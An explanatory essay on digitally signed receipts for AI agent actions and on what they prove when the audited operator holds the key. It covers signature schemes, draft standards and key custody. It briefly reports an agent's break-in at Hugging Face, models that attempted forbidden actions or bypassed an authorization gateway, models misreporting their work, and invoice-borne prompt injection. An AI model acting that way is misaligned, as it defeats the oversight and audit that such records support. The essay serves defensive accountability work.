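# Signed Records of AI Agent Actions When the Operator Holds the Key

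## What an agent's action record is and how it is signed

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email, changing a database or paying a bill, and a surrounding program carries them out. An action record is a stored entry of which agent attempted which action, when, under what permission and with what result. Since about 2024, developers have been digitally signing these records so that an auditor, a customer or a court can later check whether anyone has altered them. A receipt is a single action record with its own signature, which a company can hand over and an outsider can check without needing other records. The company that runs the agent often holds the signing key.

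Receipts matter most in a dispute. When an agent moves money or deletes files and someone suffers a loss, the only account of what happened comes from the company that ran the agent. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, calls this a first-party evidence problem because the company answers with its own logs, summary and word. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, adds that the company can rewrite the application logs, traces and audit consoles it relies on. Toraman and Sahu each have their own recording software to promote, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

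The account can also be incomplete. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an autonomous agent took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. Brian Kuan, who wrote the recording tool halo-record, said in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) that, as he read the published write-up, investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

### The parties, and five payments

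An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model proposes the next action as text. The harness is the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, and it usually writes the record of the run. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent and controls the machines it runs on. The agent acts on behalf of a customer and calls services, such as a bank or a mail provider. The verifier is whoever checks the record afterwards, such as an auditor, the customer, a regulator or a court.

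One company can fill several of these roles. A model developer may run agents on its own models, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation (Infosecurity Magazine, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). A firm that runs an agent for its own purchases is both operator and customer. The operator may also own the service, such as an in-house database, in which case it produces both the service's log and the agent's. An operator can also verify its own records, which helps it catch an intruder but gives no assurance to an outsider who doubts the operator.

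For example, a firm buys supplies for its customers through an AI purchasing agent. The firm runs the agent on its own servers, so it is the operator. It has agreed with one customer on a limit of €1,000 per payment. One day the agent makes five payments with that customer's money through the firm's bank. The fourth is for €9,000, and the others are each under the limit. The harness should leave one receipt for each payment, r1 to r5, signed with a key on the firm's servers. The customer sends an auditor, who asks whether every payment was within the limit. At first, the auditor has only what the firm hands over.

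### Fingerprints, keys and signatures

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called the file's hash or fingerprint. The receipt formats mostly use SHA-256, whose fingerprints are written as 64 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. Anyone who runs the function on the same bytes gets the same fingerprint. Changing a single comma gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a fingerprint. Sahu's sample receipt, for a user called alice, has a fingerprint that starts with 18a2a79a. If alice is changed to mallory, the receipt no longer matches that fingerprint.

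A company can record a fingerprint in place of data it would rather not share. For example, it can put the fingerprint of a payment order in a receipt and keep the order itself. If an auditor asks for the order, the company produces it, and the auditor computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the one in the receipt. However, anyone who has the fingerprint and knows the rest of the order can find the amount by trying every possibility. There are only a million amounts up to €10,000, counted in cents, and an ordinary computer can try them all in about a second. Toraman therefore lets the operator mix a secret into the fingerprint, but an auditor without the secret can then no longer check it.

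Anyone can compute a plain fingerprint without a secret, so it doesn't show who made it, and someone who alters a receipt can compute a new fingerprint for the altered version. Making a signature requires a secret. The signer's software draws a large random number, the secret key (here also called the signing key), and computes a second number from it, the public key. The signer keeps the secret key and gives the public key to everyone. To sign a message, the signer uses the secret key to compute a signature from it. Anyone can then use the public key to check whether the signature is valid for that message.

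Most of the formats use a signature scheme called Ed25519, with keys of 32 bytes and signatures of 64. Its arithmetic is short enough to give in outline. Ed25519 does its sums with points on a curve, where adding two points gives a third, and everyone starts from the same point *B*. The secret key yields a large number *a*. The public key is *A* = *aB*, meaning *B* added to itself *a* times. To sign a message *M*, the software derives a one-off number *r* from the secret key and *M*, and then computes

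*R* = *rB*,  *k* = H(*R*, *A*, *M*),  *S* = *r* + *ka*

where H is a hash function and the last sum drops all multiples of a fixed large prime. The pair (*R*, *S*) is the signature. The verifier, who has *M*, *A* and the signature, recomputes *k* and tests whether *SB* = *R* + *kA*. For a genuine signature the two sides agree, because (*r* + *ka*)*B* = *rB* + *k*(*aB*). If anyone has altered *M*, the verifier gets a different *k* and the test fails. Making a new *S* that fits takes *a*, and no one knows a feasible way to get *a* back from *A*. What a yes establishes is that someone with access to the secret key signed exactly these bytes.

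Exactness causes some trouble in practice. Receipts are small text files in JSON, a notation for named fields, and the same JSON content can take many forms, with the fields in another order or with extra spaces. A harmless reformatting would change the bytes and spoil the signature. The drafts therefore prescribe one spelling, the canonical form. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, lays out the procedure:

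1. The signing software assembles the fields, sorts them by name and strips the spaces.
2. It turns the resulting text into bytes and signs them with the secret key.
3. It attaches the signature to the receipt, along with a label naming the key.
4. The verifier rebuilds the canonical bytes from the receipt, looks up the public key under that label, and runs the check. If the check fails, the verifier must reject the receipt.

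Step 4 fails if two programs write the same value even slightly differently. Programs differ in how they write decimal fractions, for example, so Sahu advises operators to record quantities as whole numbers of a small unit (cents rather than euros), and Toraman bans fractions.

### The anatomy of a receipt

Toraman's draft has one of the more detailed receipt formats. The table shows its main fields, with values the purchasing firm might enter for r2, the second payment of the day.

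| Field | What goes in it | In r2 |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | The issuer's name for this receipt | r2 |
| `ts` | The time at which the issuer recorded it | 10:15 |
| `agent` | The agent's name, optionally its model, and the kind of authority behind the action (a person, a service, a policy or a simulation) | purchasing agent, acting under a policy |
| `action` | The tool, a risk class that the issuer assigns, and whether the action is reversible | bank payment, high risk, not reversible |
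| `paramsHash` | The fingerprint of the action's arguments | fingerprint of payee, amount and reference |
| `governance` | The policy decision or outcome, optionally with the rule and a human approver | EXECUTED |
| `chain` | The receipt's place in the sequence, the previous receipt's fingerprint and its own | 1 (the count starts at 0), fingerprint of r1, fingerprint of r2 |
| `sig` | The signature scheme, the label of the key and the signature | Ed25519, the firm's key, 64 bytes |

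The last two rows hold the receipt's own fingerprint and its signature. The software computes the fingerprint over everything in the receipt except the fingerprint itself and the signature value, then signs it with a fixed label in front that marks the result as a receipt signature. Because the signed bytes include r1's fingerprint, the signature also ties r2 to one particular version of r1.

The remaining rows hold whatever the issuer chose to write. The risk class comes from the firm's own table and the time from its own clock. Toraman defines the time as when the payment was recorded, not when it was made.

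The `governance` field needs the most careful reading because it mixes permission with result. Its value can be ALLOWED, BLOCKED, DEFERRED, EXECUTED, FAILED, ROLLED_BACK or SIMULATED. EXECUTED means that the harness dispatched or attempted the action, not that the bank moved any money. Other designs record permission and result differently. Sahu has a yes-or-no field for success and leaves the policy decision to the free-form details of the action. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), a research system for agents that use tools, records whether a call ran separately from whether it went well, and adds an error code and the fingerprint of the tool's output. The August 2026 version of Farley's draft records the decision first (allow, deny, hold for approval, or refuse because of too many requests) and the outcome of a held action in a later receipt. In Dembowski (2026), the software writes a receipt for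 a refused action before anyone attempts it. An auditor who counts receipts therefore has to know which kind of event each one records. In the purchasing case, each receipt records a payment that the harness sent to the bank.

The table doesn't include the amount, which the auditor needs. To protect privacy, Toraman forbids operators to put raw arguments in a receipt, so in this format the auditor can tell from r2 that a payment took place but not how large it was. The firm has to produce the payment order and explain how it computed the fingerprint, since the draft lets each issuer choose the method. Farley has a separate type of receipt for spending, which gives the amount and currency in plain text. We assume that the firm does the same, and that r1 to r5 each show their amount.

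In most of these designs, a component other than the model or the agent signs the record. Sahu assigns signing to the enforcement point, the component beside the agent that allows or blocks an action. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) assigns it to the runtime that executes the tool calls, which issues exactly one receipt per call. This is meant to catch a model that misreports its own work. If the model reports five search results and the receipt lists three, the software detects the mismatch. *Epistemic Guard* goes further by using a programming interface that provides no way to sign the model's prose. Both designs guard against false reports by the model but assume that the operator is honest.

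### Who is writing the formats

Much of the work is in Internet-Drafts, the working papers of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Sahu lists seven other drafts that chain records of agent actions, and grants that chaining, signing and offline checking are not new. The drafts differ mostly in what they add to these features. Sirkkavaara (2026) ties each decision to the evidence behind it. Two proposals add a signature from someone other than the operator's own recorder. xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, lets a tool's caller sign the same record as the party that ran the tool. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, has the user sign the permission before the agent starts.

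None of this is a standard. Anyone may submit an individual draft to the IETF. It expires after six months at most, and its opening page says to cite it only as "work in progress". Toraman marked the draft as intended for the "Standards Track", but the IETF's index lists no publication stream, intended status or responsible director for it. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which surveys receipt projects, found in June 2026 that the IETF group working on signed supply-chain statements had no draft of its own for AI agents' tool calls. The group's general architecture, known as SCITT, became a published IETF document the same month, and Toraman's draft builds on it.

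Besides the drafts, developers can already install working software. Agent Receipts (2026) is an open protocol with a proxy that sits between an agent and its tools and signs a receipt for every call. Asqav, described in Help Net Security's *Asqav*, is a Python kit that signs each action with a newer scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Halo-record links fingerprints in a chain that anyone can check without a key. Larger organisations have become involved more recently. Dapr, a widely available toolkit for distributed applications, can sign the execution history of agent workflows as of version 1.18, according to Techzine's *Diagrid sharpens verifiable execution for agents in Dapr*. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation took over governance of TRACE, a specification for agent records that rely on security hardware. The company OPAQUE had developed the specification with support from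 AMD, Intel and Microsoft.

Use is hard to gauge and probably still small. Infosecurity Magazine reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE library in ten weeks, but automated builds can fetch a package many times, so downloads are a poor measure of how many companies run it. Agent Receipts had 14 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2026. Kuan told Help Net Security that the people adopting halo-record were mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

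Although their records differ in fields and spelling, several of these projects put the signer on the operator's side. *Notarized Agents* notes that in Agent Receipts, the platform running the agent signs. In the product of another vendor, Attested Intelligence, the agent holds no key, and a proxy on the operator's side signs instead. The purchasing firm's set-up is therefore ordinary, since the key that signed r1 to r5 is on the servers of the company the auditor is checking.

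## What a valid signature proves when the audited party holds the key

The auditor checks the signatures on r1 to r5, and all five are valid. Receipt r4 gives a payment of €9,000 at 14:05. Suppose it also names the customer's finance director as the approver, which would excuse the firm for going over the limit. The auditor can't judge how much of this to believe without knowing what the signature scheme guarantees, and against whom.

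### The guarantee and whom it covers

Cryptographers call the guarantee unforgeability under chosen-message attack. They define it through a game between a signer and an attacker:

1. The signer draws a secret key *a* and gives the attacker the public key *A*.
2. The attacker sends the signer messages and gets a valid signature on each. The attacker may choose each message after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones.
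3. The attacker produces a message *M*′ with a signature, and wins if the signature is valid under *A* and the signer never signed *M*′.

A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

Agents make step 2 realistic. A supplier who sends the purchasing agent an invoice can influence the payee and the reference, which are part of what the harness signs. Even thousands of receipts obtained this way wouldn't help the supplier make one that the harness never signed. The documentation of Signet, an open-source tool that signs agents' tool calls, lists Ed25519's security level as 128 bits, which means that the best known attack takes around 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion steps per second.

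The definition covers only attackers who lack *a*. The firm has *a*, so it can sign any text at any time, including a true receipt, a receipt for a payment that never took place, or two receipts that show different amounts for the same payment. All of these pass the check. Sahu writes that the key "signs whatever it is given", which also holds for an intruder who can run code with the signer's privileges.

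The receipts described in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* are protected only against forgery by the language model, which has no access to the key. The runtime has access, and *Notarized Agents* concludes that these receipts can't defend against a compromised operator.

### Seven claims about r4

A reader could take at least seven different claims from r4, and only two of them follow from the signature.

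| Claim | Does it follow? | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The signed bytes are unchanged since signing | Yes | Only the public key |
| This key signed them | Yes | Only the public key |
| The firm signed them | No | Outside evidence that the key is the firm's and that nobody else could make it sign |
| The firm signed them at 14:05 | No | A clock that the firm doesn't control |
| A payment took place | No | A record from the bank |
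| It was for €9,000, to the stated payee | No | The details in the bank's record, matched to r4 |
| The finance director approved it | No | The director's own statement about this payment, from before it was sent |

A valid signature shows that r4 is unchanged only in the bytes that were signed. In Sahu's format, a receipt may carry extra fields outside those bytes, and verifiers must ignore any they don't recognise, so someone could alter a note in such a field without invalidating that receipt's signature. The signature also doesn't show that r4 is the only version, since the firm may have signed another for €900.

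An auditor needs evidence from outside the receipt to link the signing key to the firm. Sahu's receipts include the signer's public key, but an impostor can generate a new key pair, write the firm's name into a receipt, sign it and enclose the matching public key, and the signature will be valid. Chueayen (2026), in *AI Attestation Receipts*, therefore treats an enclosed key as establishing a receipt's integrity but not its issuer's identity. Farley considers a signature checked against an attacker's enclosed key worse than no signature, because it gives false assurance. Even if the auditor knows that the key is the firm's, anyone able to sign with it could have produced the signature, and how the firm stores the key determines who is able to.

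The time in r4 comes from the firm's own clock, so the firm could sign r4 next month and still date it today at 14:05.

Whether the payment took place is a question about the bank, which had no part in the signature. Toraman used to cover such matters with the phrase "real-world outcome". In July 2026, reviewers on the mailing list of the IETF's SCITT group found that this hid three claims, and the August draft separates them:

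- A named person approved this exact action before it ran.
- The downstream system, here the bank, reported a result.
- A witness observed the intended physical effect, judged by a criterion that dates from before the action.

The approval, the reported result and the physical effect of an action are separate facts, and each can be missing when the others are present. For example, the bank may report success for a payment that the director never approved. A receipt contains only a label for the approval, and no evidence of the bank's report or of a physical effect. Farley's decision receipts record an even earlier step. An "allow" receipt shows that software evaluated a policy and returned "allow", and Farley forbids verifiers to treat it as evidence that the tool ran. A missing execution receipt also does not prove that the software blocked the action, though readers can mistakenly conclude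 that it does.

A record's details can also be wrong even when nobody has falsified it. The harness records the request it sent to the bank, so if the bank deducts a fee or converts the currency, the amount that arrives will differ from the amount in r4.

The signature helps least with the finance director's approval, on which the firm's excuse rests. Toraman's format records the approver as just a string of characters. The firm can't change the name after signing without invalidating the signature, but it can write any name before signing. A receipt that names someone who never held a key passes the same checks as one that names the real approver. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions as they run, requires receipts for approved actions to give the approver's identity, decision and time. The test for this requirement checks that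 all fields are present and the signature is valid, so an invented approval would pass.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, work through a similar case, constructed for teaching. A firm states that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat interface, under a user's account, but the server that issues permissions has no record of one for that email. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the agent's record shows only that the interface logged a confirmation, whereas the firm's policy required a signed-in person to grant permission for that recipient and that attachment before the email was sent.

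In the purchasing case, the equivalent would be for the director to sign the payee and the amount before the payment. Nelson's protocol partly does this, since the user signs the scope and time window of the agent's permission with their own key. But only the director must be able to use the director's key. If the firm generates it and stores it with its own, the firm can sign as the director too. Toraman warns that separate keys prove only that the keys are distinct, and that even a key properly assigned to an approver doesn't show whether that person held the device, read the request or understood it.

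### The case for letting the operator sign

Still, many people who might want to alter the firm's records can't access its key. A database administrator might change r4 from €9,000 to €900 to protect a colleague, but can't produce a matching signature, so the next check fails. The same applies to an intruder who reaches the stored receipts but not the signing software, and to a customer who wants to inflate a claim.

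Limited evidence suggests that checking software catches this kind of tampering. Toraman reports that in July 2026 an independent program processed the 23 adversarial test files published by then and found an integrity problem in every one. In one file, each receipt was valid by itself, and the forgery was in combining them. The sample is small and comes from the project whose format was being tested. We also can't use it to estimate how often key holders lie, because a false receipt from a key holder is valid.

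Signing also makes it harder for the firm to disown a record once someone else has a copy. Suppose the firm sends the customer r4, showing €9,000, on the day of the payment and gives the auditor a €900 version a month later. The customer can then produce the original. The firm could claim that the customer had forged an unsigned receipt, but that claim is much harder to make about a signed one because the customer never had the key. Until it shares a copy, however, the firm can edit its history and re-sign the whole sequence from any point, as Sahu acknowledges.

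This benefit depends on the type of signature. *Tool Receipts* uses an HMAC, a kind of fingerprint that requires the same secret key to make and to check. A customer who could check such a receipt could also have written it, so the firm could plausibly claim that the customer did.

If the customer and the auditor compare their copies of r4, they will find that both have valid signatures, the same place in the sequence and the fingerprint of r3, but one shows €9,000 and the other €900. The firm's software should issue one receipt per payment, so the pair proves a fault on the firm's side, and anyone can check this without trusting the customer or the auditor. The pair doesn't prove which amount is right, or that anybody lied. Sahu warns that two programs writing to the same log at once will produce branches that are individually valid, and restoring a server from a backup could have the same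 effect. In Toraman's format, a verifier who receives both versions will notice the duplicate position, but no check can detect a version that the firm withholds.

### Strong against the signer, weak for it

One signature covers all of r4, including a statement that hurts the firm (the payment was for €9,000) and one that helps it (the finance director approved). The auditor should still give the amount a lot of weight and the approval very little.

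A signature is evidence of who made a statement, not of whether it is true. It matters for the amount because the firm could otherwise say that the customer doctored the receipt. It adds almost nothing to the claim of approval, because the auditor already assumes that this claim comes from the firm.

Truth is a separate matter. A receipt is good evidence for a claim to the extent that it is more likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false:

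strength = P(receipt | claim true) / P(receipt | claim false)

Invented numbers show how much the two cases can differ. Suppose that when a payment is over the limit, the firm records it correctly half the time and signs a false receipt for an amount within the limit the other half. Suppose also that a bug turns one in 10,000 payments within the limit into an over-limit receipt. A receipt for €9,000, which is over the limit, then favours the claim that the payment was over the limit by 5,000 to 1 (0.5/0.0001). A receipt such as r2, which shows an amount under the limit, favours the claim that the payment was within it by only about 2 to 1 (1/0.5), even though both receipts have valid signatures. An honest firm therefore gets little credit for r2, because a dishonest firm could have produced the same receipt.

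A statement that favours the firm carries more weight if it left the firm before any dispute arose. If the customer received r4, including the director's name, on the day of the payment, the firm can't have invented the approval after the complaint. But most of that weight comes from the early handover, and an unsigned email sent to the customer that day would have been nearly as strong evidence.

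Zhao and colleagues build the same asymmetry into their rules for auditing a claim that every action met a policy. One authenticated action that broke the policy contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the records captured every action and that each one complied. If neither condition holds, the claim is undecidable. So once the auditor accepts that r4 records a real payment, it is enough to contradict the claim that every payment was within the limit. The other four receipts could never support that claim by themselves, however good their signatures. (Courts have their own rules on a party's statements about itself.)

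### Non-repudiation

A valid signature on r4 shows that somebody used the firm's key. Security engineers often say that signatures also provide non-repudiation, meaning that signers can't later deny having signed, but the mathematics alone can't guarantee this. The firm can still claim that a thief copied the key, that malware fed r4 to the signing software, or that an employee acted without authority, and examining r4 itself can't refute any of these claims. A thief's signature on r4 would be identical to the firm's because Ed25519, as Sahu notes, is deterministic, so the same key and message always give the same 64 bytes.

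In Farley's view, once someone compromises a key, every receipt signed with it becomes suspect. A firm that disowns r4 by claiming its key was stolen therefore also undermines r1, r2, r3 and r5, and perhaps the receipts of all its other customers. It can't easily confine the damage to receipts from after the theft, because a thief can put any time on a receipt. Still, a firm with more to lose from r4 than from the rest might make the claim, and it could even leak its own key to make the story believable. Whether to believe the firm depends on facts outside the signature, such as when it reported the theft.

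Signing limits how the firm can deny r4. The firm can no longer simply claim that the customer fabricated the record. It has to say that its own security failed, which is awkward to tell people whose money it handles.

### What the drafts disclaim and what products promise

In an August 2026 draft, Toraman writes that a receipt attests two things: that the record is tamper-evident, with a signature anyone can check under the issuer's key, and that the signature covers the recorded fields. It does not attest, among other things, that the recorded inputs are true, complete or timely, that no action took place outside the part of the system that makes receipts, or that the agent was "correct, safe, or wise". Under the draft, issuers must not present a receipt as evidence of prior approval, outcome or physical effect, and checking software must not report any of these based on a receipt. A receipt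 also cannot serve as an independent account of the outcome, because the issuer is the party in question and is "never independent of itself". A verifier would need an outcome record from a separate organisation, and Toraman concedes that none of the implementations in the draft can yet establish that two signers belong to different organisations.

Criticism produced some of this caution. In the abstract of the June 2026 version, Toraman promised records of "what an autonomous agent did" and offered registration in a public log as a way to obtain non-equivocation, the assurance that an issuer isn't showing different histories to different people. In the August version, the records cover what the agent "was recorded as doing", and registration by itself no longer gives that assurance to someone checking offline. Comments in the project's software still contained the older promise, which Toraman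 retracts in the draft. Nelson also softened the protocol's abstract, which said in May 2026 that the protocol "removes the operator as a trusted third party" but by June said only that it "reduces reliance on the operator".

One could put such disclaimers in the receipts themselves. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes evidence records for changes in public registries. Each record lists the claims it supports and the claims it doesn't. Someone on the SCITT mailing list proposed a similar field for Toraman's receipts, which would state by default that the receipt doesn't prove physical completion. Toraman rejected the proposal because a new field changes the bytes of every receipt that carries it, and therefore its fingerprint and signature. He also objected that a default value doesn't show whether the issuer considered the question. Both objections are reasonable, but without the field,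 r4 can reach a reader who has never seen the disclaimers.

Product descriptions make stronger claims. João André Gomes Marques, who wrote Asqav, told Help Net Security that if someone tampers with an entry "or tries to omit one, the chain breaks". The chain does break if someone without the key removes a receipt from the middle, but the firm can omit a payment without breaking it by never signing a receipt. Farley adds that removing receipts from the end leaves every remaining link and signature valid. Asqav timestamps each signature, which can make a later rewrite harder to hide but can't reveal that a receipt was never made. Gomes Marques's IETF draft addresses some of these gaps. An earlier version requires at least one timestamp anchor, and the August 2026 version, *Compliance Receipts Profile* (Gomes Marques, 2026), includes a section on evidence of signer outages.

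Signet's page tells users they will "know exactly what your agent did, when, and prove it". Further down, the developers say a signature in this early version proves only that an agent's key signed an intent to call a certain tool, with certain parameters, at a certain time. They add that it doesn't yet prove that the server received or ran the call, or that the named owner controls the key. The signature doesn't prove the time either, because the signer supplies it. According to *Notarized Agents*, a later version lets the server sign its response as well.

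RCPT Protocol's *Receipt Chain Protocol for Trust* advertises "cryptographic proof that an authorized action was actually performed". For r4, that would be proof that the director approved the payment and that the bank made it. Toraman forbids issuers from basing either claim on a receipt. The phrase "independently verifiable" is easy to misread in the same way. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, uses it for records that the agent's operator issues. Anyone can check the signature on such a record without the operator's help, but the operator still decided what to write in it.

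## Who can make the key sign

Who could have signed r4 depends on key custody: where the firm keeps the key, and what stands between it and the people and programs that want signatures. Five questions describe any such arrangement:

1. Who can copy the key?
2. Who can order it to sign?
3. Who chooses the text it signs?
4. Who can replace or destroy it?
5. Whom does the arrangement protect against?

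Most hardware for protecting keys is designed to prevent copying. This is useful because a thief with a copy can sign on any machine, unobserved, until the firm finds out and withdraws the key. Someone who can only request signatures has to go through the signer every time, and the firm can log those requests, limit them or cut them off. But the signer still signs whatever a permitted sender submits, so a single request can produce a false receipt even if the key is never copied.

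Several people might want a false r4 that shows €900 instead of €9,000. An attacker who has compromised the agent, perhaps through instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice, might want to delay the discovery of a theft. An employee might want to cover up a mistake. The firm's management might want the lower figure because it promised the customer a limit of €1,000.

### A key in the agent's own process

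In the simplest set-up, the harness holds the secret key in memory and signs each receipt. Agent Receipts labels its sample code for this "Not for production", because anyone who can run code in the agent can forge receipts. Reading a malicious invoice doesn't by itself give a model access to the harness's memory. But many agents have tools that run commands and open files, and harnesses load third-party packages, any of which could expose the key.

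Any local program can read a receipt-signing key stored in an ordinary file. Malicious software has already stolen other secrets that were exposed in the same way. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reviews five incidents involving agents' or developers' credentials. In one of them, malicious versions of the software package Nx collected 2,349 access tokens and keys for online services from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025.

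An attacker who takes the key this way can sign the €900 version of r4 and keep signing after the firm has cleaned its server. An employee who can log in to the server or change the harness's code can do the same, and so can management. The arrangement protects the receipts only against people who cannot access the agent's process, such as the customer.

### A separate signer run by the operator

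The usual remedy is to give the key to another program. Agent Receipts' *agent-receipts-daemon* (2026) is a background program that owns the key and the store of receipts. In version 0.11.0, from May 2026, it works as follows:

1. A sender, such as the harness, reports an event over a connection within the same machine. The report names the tool and gives its input, its output, any error, and whether the call was allowed, denied or pending.
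2. The daemon asks the operating system which process and which user account are at the other end.
3. It replaces the input and output with their fingerprints and adds the receipt's number, the link to the previous receipt and the time of arrival.
4. It signs the result and stores it.

The sender can't forge the fields that the daemon adds, but it supplies the ones the auditor cares about most. A compromised harness can order €9,000 from the bank and report €900 to the daemon. The daemon will then sign a false r4 that correctly states the record number, the time and which program reported it.

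Even the protection against copying depends on the installation. The daemon won't start if other user accounts have access to the key file, but file permissions don't separate programs running under the same account. By default the key goes into the user's own directory, where an agent running under that user's account could read it. The developers expect system-wide installations to give the daemon its own account, but version 0.11.0 has no installer that does this. In that version, the project's proxy and programming kits also still signed inside their own processes, and the developers planned to move their signing to the daemon later.

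The daemon also guards against key swaps. Each time it starts, it compares its key with the public key it published earlier and refuses to run if they differ. This would expose an accidental swap or a clumsy one by an intruder, but the firm can bypass the check by deleting the old public-key file.

Pipelock works differently because it sits in the path of the agent's traffic. Its developer, Waldrep, calls this kind of signer a mediator in *Mediator Receipts*. A mediator is a separate process that observes a request, applies the policy and signs a receipt based on what it observed. A compromised agent can still send a bad payment, but it can't have €9,000 recorded as €900 if the mediator can read the payment order and records the amount.

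Waldrep sorts signers into three classes: the agent itself, a separate process within the same operator's deployment, and an entity outside that deployment. Pipelock belongs to the second class if the operator isolates it properly, but to the first if it runs under the agent's user account. Waldrep's roadmap includes outside attestation, though who the third party would be and how it would relate to the operator are open questions. Waldrep compares receipts signed by the agent to accounts that a company prepares for itself, and a mediator's receipts to reports signed by an auditor. The auditor comparison works when the agent is under suspicion, but when the operator is, a mediator on the operator's own servers is closer to an in-house bookkeeping department.

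Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, separates the two further by running an authorization gateway on a host for which the agent has no credentials. Kodathala tested 15 models in eight attack scenarios. The 14 models that completed all eight each attempted the forbidden action in between zero and five scenarios, and the gateway blocked every attempt. Kodathala grants that this is expected when the policy denies the tool, so the useful finding is that protection no longer varies with the model. In trials with two agent runtimes, the model bypassed the gateway when the runtime's built-in tools for commands, files and the web stayed switched on. The strongest of Kodathala's remedies is to keep passwords and access keys only on the gateway, so that an agent that bypasses it can't log in anywhere.

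aiAuthZ authenticates users' messages and receipts with shared-key HMAC tags, which the gateway's operator can forge. To check messages from the finance director, the gateway has to store the director's key, and whoever controls the gateway can use that key to compute a valid tag for a message the director never sent. Kodathala acknowledges that the tags do not provide non-repudiation towards third parties and that a fully compromised gateway host defeats the design. The system rejected all 25 receipts forged with a wrong key, but that test does not cover forgery by the operator, who has the right key.

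Many products keep the signing key from the agent. *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, written by the developer of Asqav for Help Net Security, recommends signing each action with "a key the agent doesn't hold". SBO3L's *Signing model* has a single rule, "the agent never signs". In *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025), a local service signs the receipts so that the agent can't deny its actions. Gupta reports that the full action sequence could be reconstructed in 85% of test episodes, compared with about 73% under ordinary log monitoring. The tests measured how well the system handled misbehaving agents, not a misbehaving operator.

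Moving the key away from the agent protects against the agent but not against the operator. The operator administers the machine that holds the key, so it can copy the key, install an altered signer, or connect the unaltered signer to a dummy bank. A single dishonest employee's options depend on their access. A developer who can change only the agent's code has the same options as an attacker who has compromised the agent, while an administrator of the signer's machine can do whatever the operator can.

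### Hardware modules and cloud key services

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that creates keys and signs data internally. Software sends it bytes and gets a signature back, and a properly configured module has no command that reveals the secret key. Cloud providers rent out the same function as a key service. Either way, the firm decides which accounts and programs may request signatures. The firm must also create the key inside the module, because if it creates the key on an ordinary computer and loads it later, another copy may survive.

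Ganesan's Agent Authenticator is a similar design for agents, though nobody has fully built it yet. A separate program keeps its keys in a security chip and signs a record of every action it authorizes or refuses. It accepts requests only from processes it launched. Ganesan points out that the chip prevents the keys from being copied, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which process asked for a signature. Ordinary software therefore has to check the requesting process, and an administrator can defeat that check. Ganesan's threat model excludes attacks by administrators of a developer's machine, but the purchasing firm administers its own servers and so could defeat the check there.

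Two parts of the design could still constrain the firm. First, the key for action records changes at intervals and is forward-secure, meaning that no one can work out earlier keys from the current one. If the chip erased last month's key, the firm couldn't use it to sign a new record today. Second, the approver of a high-risk action signs that exact action with a passkey, a key held by their own device. This would supply the evidence of approval missing from r4, as long as the firm didn't control the device.

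Even if the key is kept in a module, an attacker who compromises the harness can get the false r4 signed if the harness writes the text and has permission to request signatures. The attacker loses that ability when the firm withdraws the permission. Most employees don't have this permission, and the firm can require two people to approve any change to it. Management can order the signature as easily as before, but doing so may leave a trace. For example, if a cloud provider's own log shows six signatures for the day and the firm hands over five receipts, the auditor has reason to ask about the sixth.

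A firm could also restrict the key to one program and have the hardware prove which program is running. This would limit what text the firm could get the key to sign.

### Sealed devices in shops and lorries

German shopkeepers and European hauliers have long kept their records with sealed devices they are not allowed to alter. Their experience is evidence about how much a protected key can achieve when the audited party still supplies the input.

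In Germany, an electronic till must work with a certified security device. BSI's *Gesetzesentwurf zum Schutz vor Manipulationen an digitalen Grundaufzeichnungen* (2016), a statement by the Federal Office for Information Security on a bill against tampering with digital records, describes the procedure. The till immediately sends the details of each sale to the device. The device gives the transaction the next number, so that gaps are visible, takes the start and end times from its own time source, and computes a check value that reveals later changes. The shopkeeper therefore can't choose the number or the time, unlike the purchasing firm, which can choose both. Tax inspectors can arrive unannounced, ask for the records and check them with a software tool.

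But the shopkeeper still operates the till. A sale that nobody enters never reaches the device, and a sale entered at the wrong price still gets a valid check value. BSI therefore mentions test purchases, in which an inspector buys something and then looks for it in the records. *Zu den neuen Vorgaben des BSI bei der Kassendatenfiskalisierung* quotes BSI's security requirements for the device, which exclude threats from "temporarily or permanently not using an ERS as required by law" (an ERS is an electronic record-keeping system, such as a till).

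According to DFKA's *Neue gesetzliche Anforderungen* (2020), a guide to the rules as of mid-2020, businesses also had to register tills and security devices with the tax office, deregister them when they were taken out of use, and give customers receipts. Registration makes it harder to replace a device unnoticed, and receipts give customers copies that the shopkeeper can't alter. Businesses did not have to use a till at all. Since 2020, some providers have moved the security module to the cloud. This changes who looks after the key, but the cashier still decides what to enter.

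BSI expected determined attacks on the devices, because a legal requirement covering so many shops would create a market for ways around it. It therefore insisted on independent certification. It also noted that attacks usually exploit mistakes in how manufacturers build a system rather than flaws in its architecture.

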